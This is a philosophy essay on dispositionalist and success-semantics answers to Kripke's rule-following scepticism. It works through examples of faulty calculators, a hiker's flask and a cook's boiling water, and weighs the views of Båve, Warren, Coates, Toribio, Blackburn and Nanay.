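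This solution also relies on something other than what the speaker would do. Two people could now have exactly the same dispositions even though one was taught addition and the other learned the no-carry function from an eccentric teacher. Schlosser would say that they follow different rules. That is plausible, but then their present dispositions don't settle which rule each follows. Lessons alone don't exclude every bent rule either, since any finite set of examples fits many. Schlosser treats it as a basic fact that people and other animals tend to form general dispositions from finite examples, and he suggests that innate abilities may explain why they form the right ones.

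### An easier test

Båve thinks, in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, that a disposition to give the sum of any two numbers is the wrong test. Nobody would say that understanding "prime" means being disposed to tell, for every number, whether it is prime. He looks instead for inferences so simple that people hardly ever get them wrong.

His worked example is the concept AND. Someone who has this concept will infer "snow is white" from "snow is white and grass is green", and will infer the longer statement from the two shorter ones. More exactly, he has a concept with which he would make inferences of both kinds immediately, without relying on any other belief, if:

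> (a) he considered the inference for a suitable length of time; and
>
> (b) he had no motivating reason against it.

A motivating reason, good or bad, is something the thinker believes that moves him not to make the inference. A logician with an eccentric theory might refuse to infer "snow is white", but she has a motivating reason, so her refusal doesn't show that she lacks the concept. Båve also wants to allow for the occasional misfiring neuron, so his final version only requires these conditional statements to be true of the thinker sufficiently often during a long enough period.

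Condition (b) avoids Boghossian's endless list, since it excludes all the interfering beliefs at once. But it does so by mentioning reasons, and reasons involve beliefs. Båve answers the charge of circularity by pointing out that the concept AND doesn't appear in the conditions for having it. The conditions still assume, though, that the thinker has other beliefs with definite contents. So although they could explain what it takes to have one concept, given the rest of a person's thoughts, we couldn't use them to answer a sceptic who asks what gives any of the person's thoughts their content.

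For addition, Båve only suggests a basic inference in a footnote. Someone who believes that one group has *m* members, that another has *n*, and that nothing belongs to both would infer that the two groups together have *m* + *n* members. The speaker with matching errors would probably pass this test. If he sees 57 red bricks and 68 yellow ones, he will conclude that there are 57 + 68 bricks before he calculates the sum and gets 115. Båve accepts that even people who get most sums wrong may have the concept PLUS. So the speaker means addition, and his answer of 115 is a mistake.

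This reply gives the most convincing verdict on him of those considered here, and it explains why the brick count has authority without first assuming that 125 is right. The basic inference links "+" to the number of things in two separate groups, and counting is a way to find that number. His column method is a long calculation, so it isn't part of what it takes to have the concept. However, it is difficult to justify choosing this inference as the basic one. Båve says that the basic inference should be something obvious that we can see as a definition. But a speaker who learned sums purely as a way of arranging digits might find it obvious that 7 above 8 gives 5 below, and need persuading that "+" has anything to do with bricks.

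### Normal, general and stable dispositions

The American philosopher Jared Warren keeps the demanding test but restricts the dispositions that count. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, sets out the conditions that Warren proposed in 2020:

- The situation must be normal, which means that nothing inside or outside the speaker is interfering with his general cognitive functioning. What counts as interference depends on the situations in which his cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed.
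- The disposition must be general, so that he gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind.
- The answer must be stable. As he makes more and more independent attempts, the proportion of other answers must approach zero.

Warren uses what he calls composite dispositions to deal with enormous sums. As Guardo explains, a speaker who would die before finishing a sum may still be disposed to carry out each step. The speaker then has a composite disposition to give the answer those steps would together produce.

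Berg quotes Warren's example of a man who forgets to carry the 1 in the seventeenth step of a long sum. This is a mistake because in normal situations the man has a general and stable disposition to carry the 1 at that step. Our speaker has no such disposition. He gets 115 nearly every time he tries, even when he is healthy and well rested. So Warren's account implies that the speaker means the no-carry function and that 115 is correct. Composite dispositions extend this result to numbers with a trillion digits, because he is disposed to drop the carry at every step. The bricks could change this verdict only if the relevant situations included many in which he counted, and it isn't clear how Warren would decide which situations to include. Berg raises a similar worry about how to sort situations into kinds.

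Boghossian's cow is a problem for the simple account because the speaker misapplies "horse" to it in the dark. Berg describes a man who makes his mistake in good light. He can't tell elms from beeches and calls them both "elms", though he knows that they are different trees and that "elm" is the name of only one of them. Since his disposition is general and stable, Warren's account implies that by "elm" he means "elm or beech". If he used the two names without any pattern, he would mean nothing by either. Our speaker may also insist that "+" gives the number of bricks in two piles taken together, but on Warren's account he would mean a function that often fails to give that number.

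Berg also argues that the conditions fail to exclude some bent rules. Suppose a woman always answers 125 to 68 + 57, and her attempts are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A bent rule might require 5 on every prime-numbered attempt and 125 on the others. Her answers depart from this rule only on the prime-numbered attempts. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, so the proportion of departures approaches zero. The stability condition therefore doesn't distinguish this rule from addition, and neither does the generality condition, because the two rules agree in the overwhelming majority of cases.

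Warren accepts Boghossian's conclusion that no set of conditions will exclude every error, so he allows that people sometimes make mistakes in normal situations. Berg asks what would make them mistakes. If a speaker's dispositions in normal situations constitute what he means, there seems to be no other standard by which he could be wrong. This objection fails for occasional slips, since an unusual answer can be wrong because it departs from the speaker's usual, stable answer. But it does apply to regular errors, such as those of our speaker, who drops every carry.

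Warren could add that a speaker is often disposed to defer to others. Our speaker might give up 115 if a teacher told him it was wrong. Berg replies that this takes the standard of correctness from outside the speaker and so abandons dispositionalism. This reply seems too quick, because a willingness to defer is as much one of the speaker's dispositions as his habit of dropping the carry. But asking a teacher is then a third way to investigate, and Warren has to explain why it has authority over the other two and what the teacher means by "+". If she has the same habits on paper, she will take 57 from 115, get 68 and tell him he was right.

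## Coates's account, tested on two identical calculators

A factory makes a cheap calculator that adds two-digit numbers. On one of them, a worker forgets to solder in the wire that takes the carry from the units to the tens, so when somebody keys in 57 + 68, the display shows 115. Another factory makes a classroom gadget that shows children what happens to their sums if they don't carry. Its engineers copy the calculator and leave out the same wire on purpose. The faulty calculator and the gadget have the same parts in the same places, and both compute a bent function:

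> f(x, y) = x + y, if the last digits of x and y add up to less than 10
>
> f(x, y) = x + y − 10, otherwise

The customer who bought the calculator can return it, because 115 is the wrong answer, but the teacher who bought the gadget has no reason to complain. If the shop mixed up the boxes, nobody could tell by opening the machines which one was broken. Soldering in the missing wire would repair the calculator but ruin the gadget.

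Blackburn uses a pair of machines like this to illustrate Kripke's objection from error. The machines are physically alike, so they have the same dispositions, and the simple dispositional account implies that both compute f without making mistakes. Adding extended dispositions doesn't change this result, because neither machine is disposed to check an answer or replace it. Blackburn accepts that the standard that makes 115 a mistake for the calculator comes from outside it. He still thinks a dispositional account can be defended if it appeals to more than the simple disposition to give answers.

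Kripke argues, as Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism*, that an output counts as a malfunction only relative to the program the machine is running. We therefore can't distinguish the calculator from the gadget by saying that only the calculator is malfunctioning, because that assumes an answer to the original question of which program it is running. Gears stick and components melt in any real machine, so we always idealise when we say what program it runs. The missing wire is a fault if the ideal is addition, but if the ideal is f, having the wire would be the fault.

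Kripke also turned this argument against functionalism, which treats mental states much like the states of a program and which, according to Burgess (2016), he described as the dominant position in the philosophy of mind in his own country. If Kripke is right, we can't explain what someone means by citing the program that her brain runs, because the same doubt applies to the program. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that the argument doesn't defeat the usual account of physical computation and that the account isn't circular. His treatment of the wire that fails after 57 pulses suggests that we can defend the account by asking what the system would have done if it had stayed as it was. But the calculator never had its carry wire, so this test seems to give f for both machines.

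None of this is a problem if we are only interested in calculators. A hammer with a loose head is faulty because people want to drive nails with it, and nobody thinks it has made an error. Perhaps 115 is likewise a mistake only because the customer wanted the sum. The numerals on the display would then get their content from the people who make and use the machine. Philosophers use the term "original intentionality" for content that a system has in its own right. People are supposed to have original intentionality, so the dispositionalist must say what people have that the calculators lack.

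### Fixing an extension and intending it

Coates (1997), in *Meaning, mistake and miscalculation*, offers an answer to the objection from error, which he argues combines several different arguments. He had already discussed Kripke's criticisms of the dispositional view in a short note, *Kripke's sceptical paradox* (1986). Two of the arguments raise what he regards as the central problems. A dispositionalist must explain what fixes the extension of a speaker's word, and what makes it true that she intends to use the word with that extension and so is justified in her use. Coates distinguishes three other variants, which he thinks a dispositionalist can also meet.

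An example shows why the two central problems are different. Someone with hay fever sneezes at grass pollen. A list of the things that make her sneeze would be a sort of extension, but she doesn't intend her sneezes to pick out grass pollen. If she started to sneeze at dust as well, she might be annoyed, but she wouldn't think that she had sneezed incorrectly. An account that only told us which things a speaker's word goes with would not distinguish using the word from sneezing.

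For the first problem, Coates adapts Blackburn's suggestion that a speaker's extended dispositions fix the extension of her word. He adds that, for many ordinary words, it is incoherent to suppose that someone is disposed to make systematic mistakes. This is easiest to believe about colour words. Suppose a man calls lemons, canaries and egg yolks "red" in every light, and never corrects himself after looking more closely. Unless he means to use the word as other people do, it is hard to see what could make it true that he means red and is always wrong. It is more natural to say that he means yellow, in which case there are no errors in his use of the word for an account to explain.

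Coates therefore thinks the sceptical problem doesn't apply in the same way to all of language. This seems right for some words, but it doesn't help with Berg's man, who calls beeches "elms". It also doesn't obviously help with "+", because a speaker can reliably get wrong answers by one method and right answers by another.

### Homeostasis

Coates answers the second problem with second-order dispositions. A speaker who intends to use a word with a certain extension is disposed to maintain a consistent pattern in her extended dispositions to use it. Toribio, in *Meaning, dispositions and normativity*, explains that this is what Coates means by "homeostasis". Biologists use the word for the way a body keeps its internal state steady, for example by sweating until it cools down.

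The speaker who forgets to carry illustrates the difference between the two orders. When she crosses out 115 and writes 125, she is changing an answer, and her disposition to make that change is one of her extended dispositions. Suppose she notices that she has crossed out a lot of answers this week, all of them in sums with a carry. She starts writing a small 1 above the tens column, and from then on she gets 125 at the first attempt. This time she has changed one of her dispositions to answer, because it didn't fit with the others.

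Second-order dispositions might also help with the speaker whose written sums disagree with his brick counts. He may be disposed to remove such conflicts in a particular way. If he would change his column method until it matched the bricks, he means addition. If he would change the way he counts, he means the no-carry function. But he may not be disposed to do one rather than the other, and a preference for consistency doesn't settle which function he means, because a man who drops the carry and also learns to leave out the extra bricks is as consistent as a man who does neither.

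Coates claims that second-order dispositions provide a principled way to distinguish systems that have original intentionality from those that don't. He applies this test to animals and machines alike, so a language model could in principle pass it. Both calculators fail because nothing in either of them maintains its disposition to drop the carry or to do anything else. On this view, neither machine means addition or f, and the customer's calculator is faulty only by the customer's standards.

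### Three machines

Comparing the plain calculator with two more complicated machines shows how demanding this test is. The first has three separate adders and displays whatever answer at least two of them give. The second does the same, but when one adder's answer differs from that of the other two, a control unit changes that adder's connections until all three give the same answer. In each of these machines, one adder lacks its carry wire.

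| Machine | First time it gets 57 + 68 | Next time it gets 57 + 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain calculator without the carry wire | Displays 115 | Displays 115 |
| Three adders and a vote | The adders give 125, 125 and 115, and it displays 125 | The adders give 125, 125 and 115 again |
| Three adders, a vote and a control unit | The adders give 125, 125 and 115, it displays 125, and the control unit alters the third adder | All three adders give 125 |

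The machine that only takes a vote is a difficult case. It keeps displaying the sum even when one adder fails, so in a sense it maintains its disposition to add. But a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot without regulating its temperature, since it slows the loss of heat but can't restore heat already lost. Similarly, the vote prevents a bad adder from affecting the display but doesn't repair the adder. If a second adder lost its carry wire, the machine would switch to displaying 115, and nothing in it would tend to change it back. Its vote resembles the speaker's disposition to cross out an answer more than her decision to start writing down the carry. The machine therefore fails Coates's test if the test requires a system to restore its dispositions.

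The machine with the control unit does restore them, so it seems to pass. Coates might object that his account concerns dispositions to use words, and that this machine only lights up numerals. But he can't require the numerals to have a meaning already, because meaning is what he wants to explain. If he required a language like ours, he would also exclude most animals, although he presents his test as applying to them.

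Very few people would say that this machine means something by "+" in its own right. The original puzzle also returns when we build two of them. Suppose that one factory wants a machine that adds, but its workers leave the carry wire out of two of the three adders. A second factory wants a machine that computes f, but a worker puts the wire into one adder by mistake. The two machines are identical. Given 57 + 68, each gets 115 from two adders and 125 from the third, and its control unit then alters the third adder to drop the carry. The first factory would say that its machine has destroyed its only good adder, while the second would say that its machine has repaired its only bad one.

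Coates could accept that the two machines are alike and say that both mean f. If a loose connection later makes one adder answer 125, both machines will treat this as a departure from the pattern, so it will be an error by their own standard. The factories' intentions are irrelevant because the machines don't get their content from the factories. This reply is consistent, and it lets us attribute some errors to each machine, which we couldn't do with the plain calculators.

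But suppose that the first factory's machine adds correctly for ten years until two of its adders lose their carry wires in one night, and the control unit then alters the third adder to match. The machine has maintained agreement among its adders, but it has lost the pattern it followed for ten years. A control unit with a record of past answers could restore the two damaged adders instead. Even so, the record would contain only finitely many sums, so it would fit many bent functions as well as addition.

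Pinto, in *Naturalism and the Metasemantic Account of Concepts*, raises a related doubt about José Luis Bermúdez's proposal that theories of concepts include a disposition to recognise mistakes. Pinto argues that we can't use this disposition to distinguish someone who misuses a concept from someone who lacks it and so can't use it correctly or incorrectly. The control unit gives some support to his doubt. It detects every disagreement between the adders, but we can describe everything it does without deciding whether the machine has a concept of addition.

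A distinction from Toribio's later work helps to say what the machine lacks. In *Normativity* (Toribio 2008), she separates three ways in which something can go wrong:

- A system malfunctions when some part of it doesn't work properly, as when arthritis makes a person fall on the steps outside her house.
- In mindless misrepresentation, the system works properly but still gets the world wrong. An optical illusion makes the person see ten steps where there are twelve, and she falls, though nobody could blame her for it.
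- In cognitive error, the thinker is answerable for the mistake. Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and has learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis. He nevertheless asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. We can ask him for his reasons, and he can see for himself what is wrong with them.

Toribio thinks that biological theories of content can explain the first two but not the third, which she calls the hard problem of normativity. The machine's errors look like malfunctions. We can explain what its control unit did, but we can't ask the machine to defend its answer. The speaker who forgets to carry is more like Joe. If a friend challenges her answer of 115, she can check her working and see that she left out the 1. Coates wants to explain how a speaker is justified in her use of a word, and probably nothing in the machine corresponds to a justification.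 The test would be more credible as a necessary condition for original intentionality than as a sufficient one.

### Toribio's objection

In her reply to Coates, Toribio argues that second-order dispositions can't solve the problem even for people. For Coates, a second-order disposition regulates the coordinated responses that make up a speaker's first-order dispositions. Toribio objects that it can do this effectively only if those first-order dispositions can be identified independently of it. Kripke's sceptic questions whether they can, so Coates has to take for granted the first-order dispositions he needs to establish.

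Kripke's original example shows how the argument might work. Suppose a speaker's past answers fit both addition and quus, and she has a second-order disposition to continue the pattern in her use of "+". If the pattern is addition, 125 continues it for 68 + 57 and an answer of 5 needs correcting; if the pattern is quus, the reverse is true. A disposition to "stay consistent" therefore doesn't determine which answer is correct until we know which pattern it preserves, and that is what the sceptic was asking us to say.

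Kowalenko (2003), in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, makes a similar point about dispositions in general. We can't observe a disposition directly, so we have to infer it from what people do. Kowalenko compares this to drawing a curve through points on a graph, where many curves fit the same points and we choose the one that seems best. The sceptic asks what justifies that choice, and Kowalenko suspects that the answer will have to include pragmatic considerations. This would be awkward for Coates, because the content of a speaker's concepts would then depend partly on the purposes of the people who describe her, and original intentionality isn't supposed to depend on anyone else.

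The best answer to Toribio is that a regulator doesn't need to identify what it regulates. In many thermostats, a strip of metal bends as the room cools and switches on the heating, without anybody having to describe the temperature. Likewise, the control unit responds to a difference between electrical signals, whatever we think the machine is computing. If "identifiable" means that somebody must be able to tell which dispositions the speaker has, Toribio's requirement is too strong. Jones (2011) stresses in *Semantic Scepticism* that Kripke's challenge is primarily about which facts there are, so the sceptic can't win by pointing out how hard it is to discover the speaker's dispositions.

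Coates can also repeat Blackburn's point about the "shmittle" glass that doubts about unobserved occasions count against dispositions of every kind. Suppose the speaker would in fact say 125, and would in fact work to get her old habit back if a blow to the head made her say 5. Then her second-order disposition preserves a pattern that includes 125, and quus doesn't fit that pattern.

This answer works for sums that she could do. For sums too long for her to finish, she has no habit to lose and nothing to restore, so second-order dispositions add nothing to Blackburn's second clause. The regulator raises another problem. When the control unit alters a sound adder to match two damaged ones, we would naturally say that the unit has made a mistake. But if a consistent pattern is just whatever pattern the unit maintains, it can't be wrong about which adder to alter. We could add another unit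 to correct the first, but whatever pattern the highest unit maintained would still count as right.

According to Jones, the leading naturalistic accounts of meaning either fail to give our words determinate extensions or do so by presupposing the semantic notions they were supposed to explain. Coates's phrase "consistent pattern" raises the same problem. If it means the absence of physical conflict, many bent functions are consistent. If it means that the speaker keeps using the word with the same meaning, the account is circular.

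Toribio also denies that Coates has explained normativity, but Coates's position is stronger here. Meaning addition by "+" may imply only that a speaker ought to say 125 if she wants to keep to what she meant before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he had only hypothetical prescriptivity in mind. A second-order disposition to maintain her use of the word is a plausible account of what it is to want to keep to her earlier meaning. First-order dispositions alone would not explain why she should care whether today's answer fits with yesterday's. If she ought to say 125 whatever she wanted, it is hard to see how a disposition of any order could account for the obligation.

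It is less clear that she can know about this disposition without inference, since she may never have exercised it. Guardo's version of the normativity objection requires such knowledge. Jones would reject that requirement, because he argues that meaning isn't normative in any sense that would rule out facts about meaning from the start. He still thinks the naturalistic accounts fail. If he is right, the more serious problem for Coates is explaining what fixes a word's extension, not why the speaker is obliged to respect it.

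### Practical breakdowns

Toribio thinks Coates's own paper suggests a more effective reply to the sceptic, because Coates also appeals to practical breakdowns. The machines show why these breakdowns might help. Suppose someone connects the first factory's machine, with its two damaged adders, to a system that orders tiles. For two walls that need 57 and 68 tiles, it orders 115, and the tiler runs out ten tiles short. If the control unit alters the adders whenever an order falls short, it will no longer adjust the good adder to match the damaged ones, but will keep changing all three until they give 125.

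The shortage of tiles depends on the size of the walls, not on what the adders are disposed to do, how the control unit compares them or what the factory wanted. So it could show that most of the adders were wrong, which their agreement with each other could never show. But using the shortage as the test also makes what counts as an error depend on the machine's job. An identical machine used to print classroom examples of forgotten carries would fail whenever it gave 125, and its identical control unit would then push the adders towards f.

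## Success semantics, tested on a drink from a flask

The machine that ordered tiles had a single job, and that job determined whether 115 was an error. But a belief can serve many purposes. A hiker who thinks there is water in her flask may drink from it, rinse her eye from it or empty it over a campfire, depending on what she wants. Success semantics uses this variety to work out what her belief is about.

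The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in *Facts and Propositions* (1927). His example is a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar. Refusing them is useful if the caterpillars are poisonous and useless if they aren't, and Ramsey suggested that we might call a set of actions like this a belief that they are poisonous. As Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, points out, Ramsey meant this only for simple beliefs, not for the ones people put into words. J. T. Whyte (1990) applied it to every belief. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey’s Principle Re-Situated*, call the result Ramsey's principle:

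> A belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that the actions it leads to fulfil the desires behind them.

When the hiker is thirsty, a mental state leads her to unscrew the cap and drink. Drinking will quench her thirst if there is water in the flask but not if the flask is empty, so the state is a belief that the flask contains water. If she drinks and gets only air, the principle correctly implies that her belief was false, because the condition that would have guaranteed success didn't hold.

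The truth condition of her belief is different from the result she wants. Quenching her thirst and putting out a fire are different results, but both depend on water in the flask. Dokic and Engel stress that the principle identifies the condition that stays the same while her desires change. The principle also covers actions she would take but never does. Dokic and Engel restrict it to beliefs a person holds outright. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of rain may stay home to avoid a wet picnic. He gets what he wants whether or not it rains, so his success doesn't show that his belief was about rain.

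Because the principle mentions desires, it needs an account of what fulfils them. A desire can go away without being fulfilled. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* observes that a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, but won't encourage anyone to drink sour milk the next time they are hungry. Whyte therefore proposed that a basic desire is fulfilled by whatever ends it in a way that encourages the person to do the same again. He saw that the problem of error could return here, since someone who wants real cherries but can't tell them from imitations will find the imitations just as encouraging. Dokic and Engel deny that we can explain what satisfies desires independently of beliefs, and their defence of the principle doesn't commit them to explaining content in naturalistic terms. The hiker's thirst is simple enough for us to leave this problem aside.

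### Separating one belief from the others

The hiker never acts on one belief alone. She also believes that the flask is clean, and if she is wrong, drinking from it may make her ill even though there is water in it. In his own *Success Semantics*, Blackburn (2005) remarks that an agent may have any amount of "rubbish in her head" that could misdirect her. So the truth of one belief can't guarantee success, though the truth of all the beliefs behind an action might.

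Nanay compares the standard solution to solving simultaneous equations. If we know only that x + y = 7, x could be anything. If we also know that x + z = 9 and y + z = 10, x must be 3. Similarly, an action depends on several beliefs at once, but each belief also contributes to other actions alongside different beliefs.

| What the hiker does | Liquids that would work | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
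| Drinks to quench her thirst | Water, lemonade | The flask is clean |
| Rinses her eye to stop it hurting | Water, saline solution | The flask is clean, and the pain comes from grit |
| Pours it on a campfire to put it out | Water, lemonade, saline solution | The fire is burning wood, not fat |

The same state of mind is involved in all three actions, and we want to know what it is about. If we considered only the drink, it could be a belief that the flask contains either water or lemonade. But lemonade would sting her eye, and saline solution would make her thirstier. If the truth of the belief is to be enough for both drinking and rinsing to succeed, given that her other beliefs are true, it must be a belief that the flask contains water.

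These two actions also need a clean flask, so the belief could still be that the flask contains water and is clean. The campfire rules this out, because water from a dirty flask puts out a fire just as well. Her belief that the flask is clean must therefore be a separate one, which takes part in the first two actions but not the third. We can find its content by looking at what else it leads her to do, such as filling the flask with soup. For this method, we need to know which of her states took part in which actions, but not what any of them is about beforehand.

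### A hole in the flask

If the flask has a hole just below the neck, above the water level, nothing leaks while it stands upright in her rucksack. But when she tips it to drink, the water runs out over her sleeve, and she stays thirsty. She correctly believed that the flask contained water and that the water was clean, and she had no belief about whether the flask had a hole. In the original example, from *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas 2018), the drinker believes that he poured water into the flask, which stays true even if all the water has leaked out.

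If the truth of her beliefs guarantees success, as Ramsey's principle implies, at least one of them must have been false, but it's hard to find a false one.

Robert Brandom raised this objection against Whyte in 1994, writing that "ignorance is no less a threat than error" to the guarantee of success (quoted in Dokic and Engel). There is no end to the things an agent might not know. The cap could be stuck, or something in the flask could have made the water undrinkable. John Perry adds that the hiker's usual way of drinking would fail where gravity is much weaker, because the water would fly into her face. She can't plausibly have a belief about each of these possibilities.

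Perry would limit the guarantee to normal circumstances. But then the theory would have to explain which circumstances are normal without relying on the contents of her beliefs. Earlier attempts to do that had trouble with the cases of the fox at dusk and the currawong.

### Beliefs that nothing is in the way

Dokic and Engel try to keep the guarantee without this limit. They compare action with knowledge. A woman who sees through the window that it is raining is in a position to know that her eyes are working, though she has probably not thought about them. Likewise, if she picks up a glass, she is in a position to know that it wasn't glued to the table. They call a belief implicit if a person's experience would justify her in forming it, whether or not she ever does. So a hiker who succeeds in drinking from her flask implicitly knows that no hole or stuck cap prevented her, and she didn't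 need to consider these dangers beforehand.

González de Prado Salas objects that this supplies implicit beliefs in the wrong cases. The principle requires a false belief when the hiker fails, but with water running down her sleeve, she has no justification for believing the flask is sound. Her experience would at best justify the belief that something went wrong, which is true. Dokic and Engel could reply that their argument concerns only intentional actions that succeed, since they distinguish a genuine action from a mere attempt. But an account that covers only successes can't determine which failures are due to false beliefs.

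Whyte's solution is to give the agent a general belief that there are no obstacles. When the flask leaks, this belief is false, so the principle that true beliefs guarantee success still holds. Nanay thinks we could define this belief in two ways, neither of which helps. We could define it as a belief nobody would act without. But the hiker's drinking shows only that she doesn't believe there is an obstacle, not that she believes there isn't one. People also act when they think they have only a chance of success, as when someone tries the handle of a shop door at closing time. Alternatively, we could define it as whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, but this makes the principle true by definition.

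The problem arises if the extra belief is "if my other beliefs are true, my action will succeed". If this belief and the others are true, success follows logically, whatever the others are about. We could even interpret the state that makes the hiker drink as a belief that the flask is blue. The extra belief would then be that if the flask is blue, drinking from it will quench her thirst. If both beliefs are true, drinking is guaranteed to quench her thirst, so this guarantee gives us no reason to say that she has a belief about water. Brandom and Nanay both conclude that a general belief of this kind makes Ramsey's principle empty.

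González de Prado Salas thinks this criticism is too quick, because we can still learn what a belief is about by comparing the different actions it leads to. He seems to be right. The hiker would also have quenched her thirst from a green flask, so her success doesn't depend on the flask's colour. But here we find the content of her belief from the conditions her success depends on, and the guarantee contributes nothing.

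### Starting from success

Blackburn drops the guarantee. He argues that besides the rubbish in an agent's head, there may be any number of obstacles in her surroundings that she has never thought of, so no fact can ensure that she succeeds. Instead of asking what would make an action succeed, he takes actions that do succeed and asks why. His proposal, in the version reprinted in *Practical Tortoise Raising* (2010), is roughly this:

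> A term refers to a thing if and only if, when actions based on beliefs containing the term succeed, they typically succeed at least partly because of something about that thing.

He applies this to terms, the parts that make up beliefs, because people rarely or never use some whole sentences. The hiker may never have thought about whether her flask would fit in a letterbox, but the term she would use for the flask in that thought also occurs in many beliefs she acts on. She quenches her thirst partly because the flask contains water, and she finds it in the dark partly because it is in the side pocket. The facts that explain her successes differ, but they are all about the flask, so her term refers to the flask.

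The hole is no longer a counterexample. Her attempt to drink failed, so there is no success to explain, and the proposal does not imply that any of her beliefs was false. But if the flask had been empty, she would have been wrong about it, because her term would still refer to the flask, which would contain no water.

Blackburn's approach also suggests an answer to the disjunction problem. When the speaker who mistook a cow for a horse has a successful ride on another occasion, it is partly because the animal is a horse, so a failure with a cow doesn't make "horse" apply to cows. But false beliefs sometimes lead to success too. The word "typically" has to exclude these lucky cases, and González de Prado Salas doubts that Blackburn can say which cases are typical without relying on the content he wants to explain. Counting the most frequent successes probably wouldn't be enough.

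### Water that boils but won't cook pasta

González de Prado Salas also argues that Blackburn still faces the problem of obstacles. A successful action depends on the absence of obstacles as well as on what the agent has in mind, so both help to explain the success. Blackburn expects that we can remove these background conditions from the explanation by comparing different actions, as we did with the clean flask. In the following example, the comparison never seems to end.

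A cook believes that the water in a pot is boiling. He adds fresh pasta that has gone rotten, and the meal is a failure. Good pasta is no part of what he believed about the water, as another action based on the same belief shows. He could use the water to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C, and rotten pasta wouldn't interfere with that. A lot of salt would, because salty water boils at a higher temperature, but it wouldn't spoil the pasta. Comparing the two actions therefore excludes both good pasta and the absence of much salt from the content of the belief.

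At very low air pressure, however, water boils at a much lower temperature. The pasta won't cook properly and the thermometer reading will be wrong, so comparing these two actions doesn't remove the condition that the pressure is high enough. A third action may remove it, because low pressure doesn't matter if the cook only wants to show a child what boiling looks like. But somebody could knock the pot over a second after he begins, whichever of the three things he is doing.

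| Obstacle | Cooking pasta | Calibrating a thermometer | Showing a child what boiling looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten pasta | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A lot of salt | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Very low air pressure | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Somebody knocks the pot over | Fails | Fails | Fails |

We could look for a fourth action that would succeed even then, but another obstacle might prevent all four. González de Prado Salas imagines a wizard whose spell thwarts exactly the actions the cook is disposed to base on this belief.

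This matters because it leaves rivals to the ordinary content of the belief. One rival is that the water is boiling and nobody is about to knock over the pot. If the cook believed that, he would be mistaken whenever the water was boiling and a child was about to bump into the stove, so we would again have attributed an error to someone who hasn't made one. The wizard example gives another rival, which is much like a bent rule because nobody has ever cast such a spell.

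Adding more actions to the comparison helps only if the agent is disposed to perform them. Young children and animals use each representation for only a few purposes, and adults have limits too. An eleventh-century person had beliefs about chairs but probably couldn't easily imagine using one without gravity. We might include actions she would perform if she had a richer imagination, but we would have to decide how to enrich it, and different choices would give her beliefs different contents. Kripke made a similar objection about the speaker with extra brain matter.

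Brandom suggested comparing the cook's actions with others that don't depend on the belief. If a condition is needed for those actions too, we can remove it from the belief's content. This would remove general conditions such as the presence of oxygen, but not those that matter only for actions involving the pot. González de Prado Salas adds that the method also removes too much. The cook may have other beliefs about the water, such as that it is in the pot, and any truth conditions they share with this one would be removed from its content.

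Bringing in evolution does not obviously help either. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the relevant conditions are those that held when an organism's ancestors succeeded and that explain why natural selection favoured the mechanism producing the representation. But the ancestors, too, could succeed only if many obstacles were absent, and González de Prado Salas sees no guarantee that those conditions differed from one action to another.

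### What made the difference

Blackburn replies to at least part of this by suggesting that the explanations he relies on may be contrastive, meaning that they explain why one thing happened rather than another. We then cite what made the difference and leave out what was the same in both cases. Without some restriction like this, he says, we would always be referring to oxygen or the gravitational field. Yesterday the cook put his pasta in before the water boiled, and it came out hard. Today the water was boiling, and the pasta is fine. Gravity and air pressure were the same on both days, so the boiling water explains his success.

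This gives a sensible answer, but the answer depends on the comparison we choose. If the cook works in a harbour in winter and in a high mountain hut in summer, we could ask why his pasta turns out better in the harbour. The water boils in both places, and the difference is the air pressure.

González de Prado Salas illustrates the problem with a bird catching an insect. Someone interested in aerodynamics may explain the catch by the state of the air. Others would ignore the air and might also leave out the insect's path, although the path could well be part of what the bird represents. He also notes that Blackburn speaks of "total explanations", which presumably include all the background conditions. If the right explanation depends on the explainer's interests, then so does the content of the bird's representation, and the bird doesn't have that content in its own right.

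Perhaps the agent's own history could determine the comparison. We would look at the occasions when the cook acted on his belief and ask what distinguished the successes from the failures. This would eliminate obstacles that have never occurred, such as the wizard and, for a cook who has always lived by the sea, air pressure. But it would keep some that have occurred. In a busy kitchen, where people sometimes knock over pots, the absence of such accidents would be one of the things that distinguished the successes from the failures.

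González de Prado Salas doesn't claim that his argument against Blackburn is decisive. It counts mainly against the claim that success determines exactly what the cook believes about the water, and it gives us no reason to doubt that his belief is about the water. Some people's beliefs may in fact be indeterminate in this way. A cook who has always lived by the sea and thinks that boiling water is always scalding hot may have no disposition that distinguishes "boiling" from "bubbling and scalding hot". The result is harder to accept for the pot that somebody is about to knock over, because nobody would say that the cook's belief was partly about whether that would happen.

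### Representations that guide the hand

Nanay agrees that true beliefs don't guarantee success. To save the theory, he restricts it to what he calls pragmatic representations, the mental states that immediately precede and guide a bodily action. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent its location, size and weight, or she wouldn't know where to reach, how far to open her hand or how hard to lift.

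Nanay argues that these states aren't beliefs. In a science museum demonstration, visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left and then throw a basketball at a basket. They miss at first but learn to throw accurately. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they relearn their old throw. Nanay holds that during this second round they see the basket where it is and believe that it is there. Something that guides their throw has changed while their beliefs and experience have stayed the same.

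Nanay also replaces the guarantee with a claim about probability. If R is a pragmatic representation, then:

> P(success | R is correct) > P(success | R is incorrect)

This has to hold whatever else is going on in the agent's mind, even if her other mental states are mistaken. R is correct under the condition that raises the probability of success in this way. Getting R right helps with reaching for an apple as well as with grasping it, so Nanay takes the relevant action to be the largest one that getting R right helps with. Lifting the apple is too large an action, because someone could grasp it correctly and still be mistaken about how to lift it.

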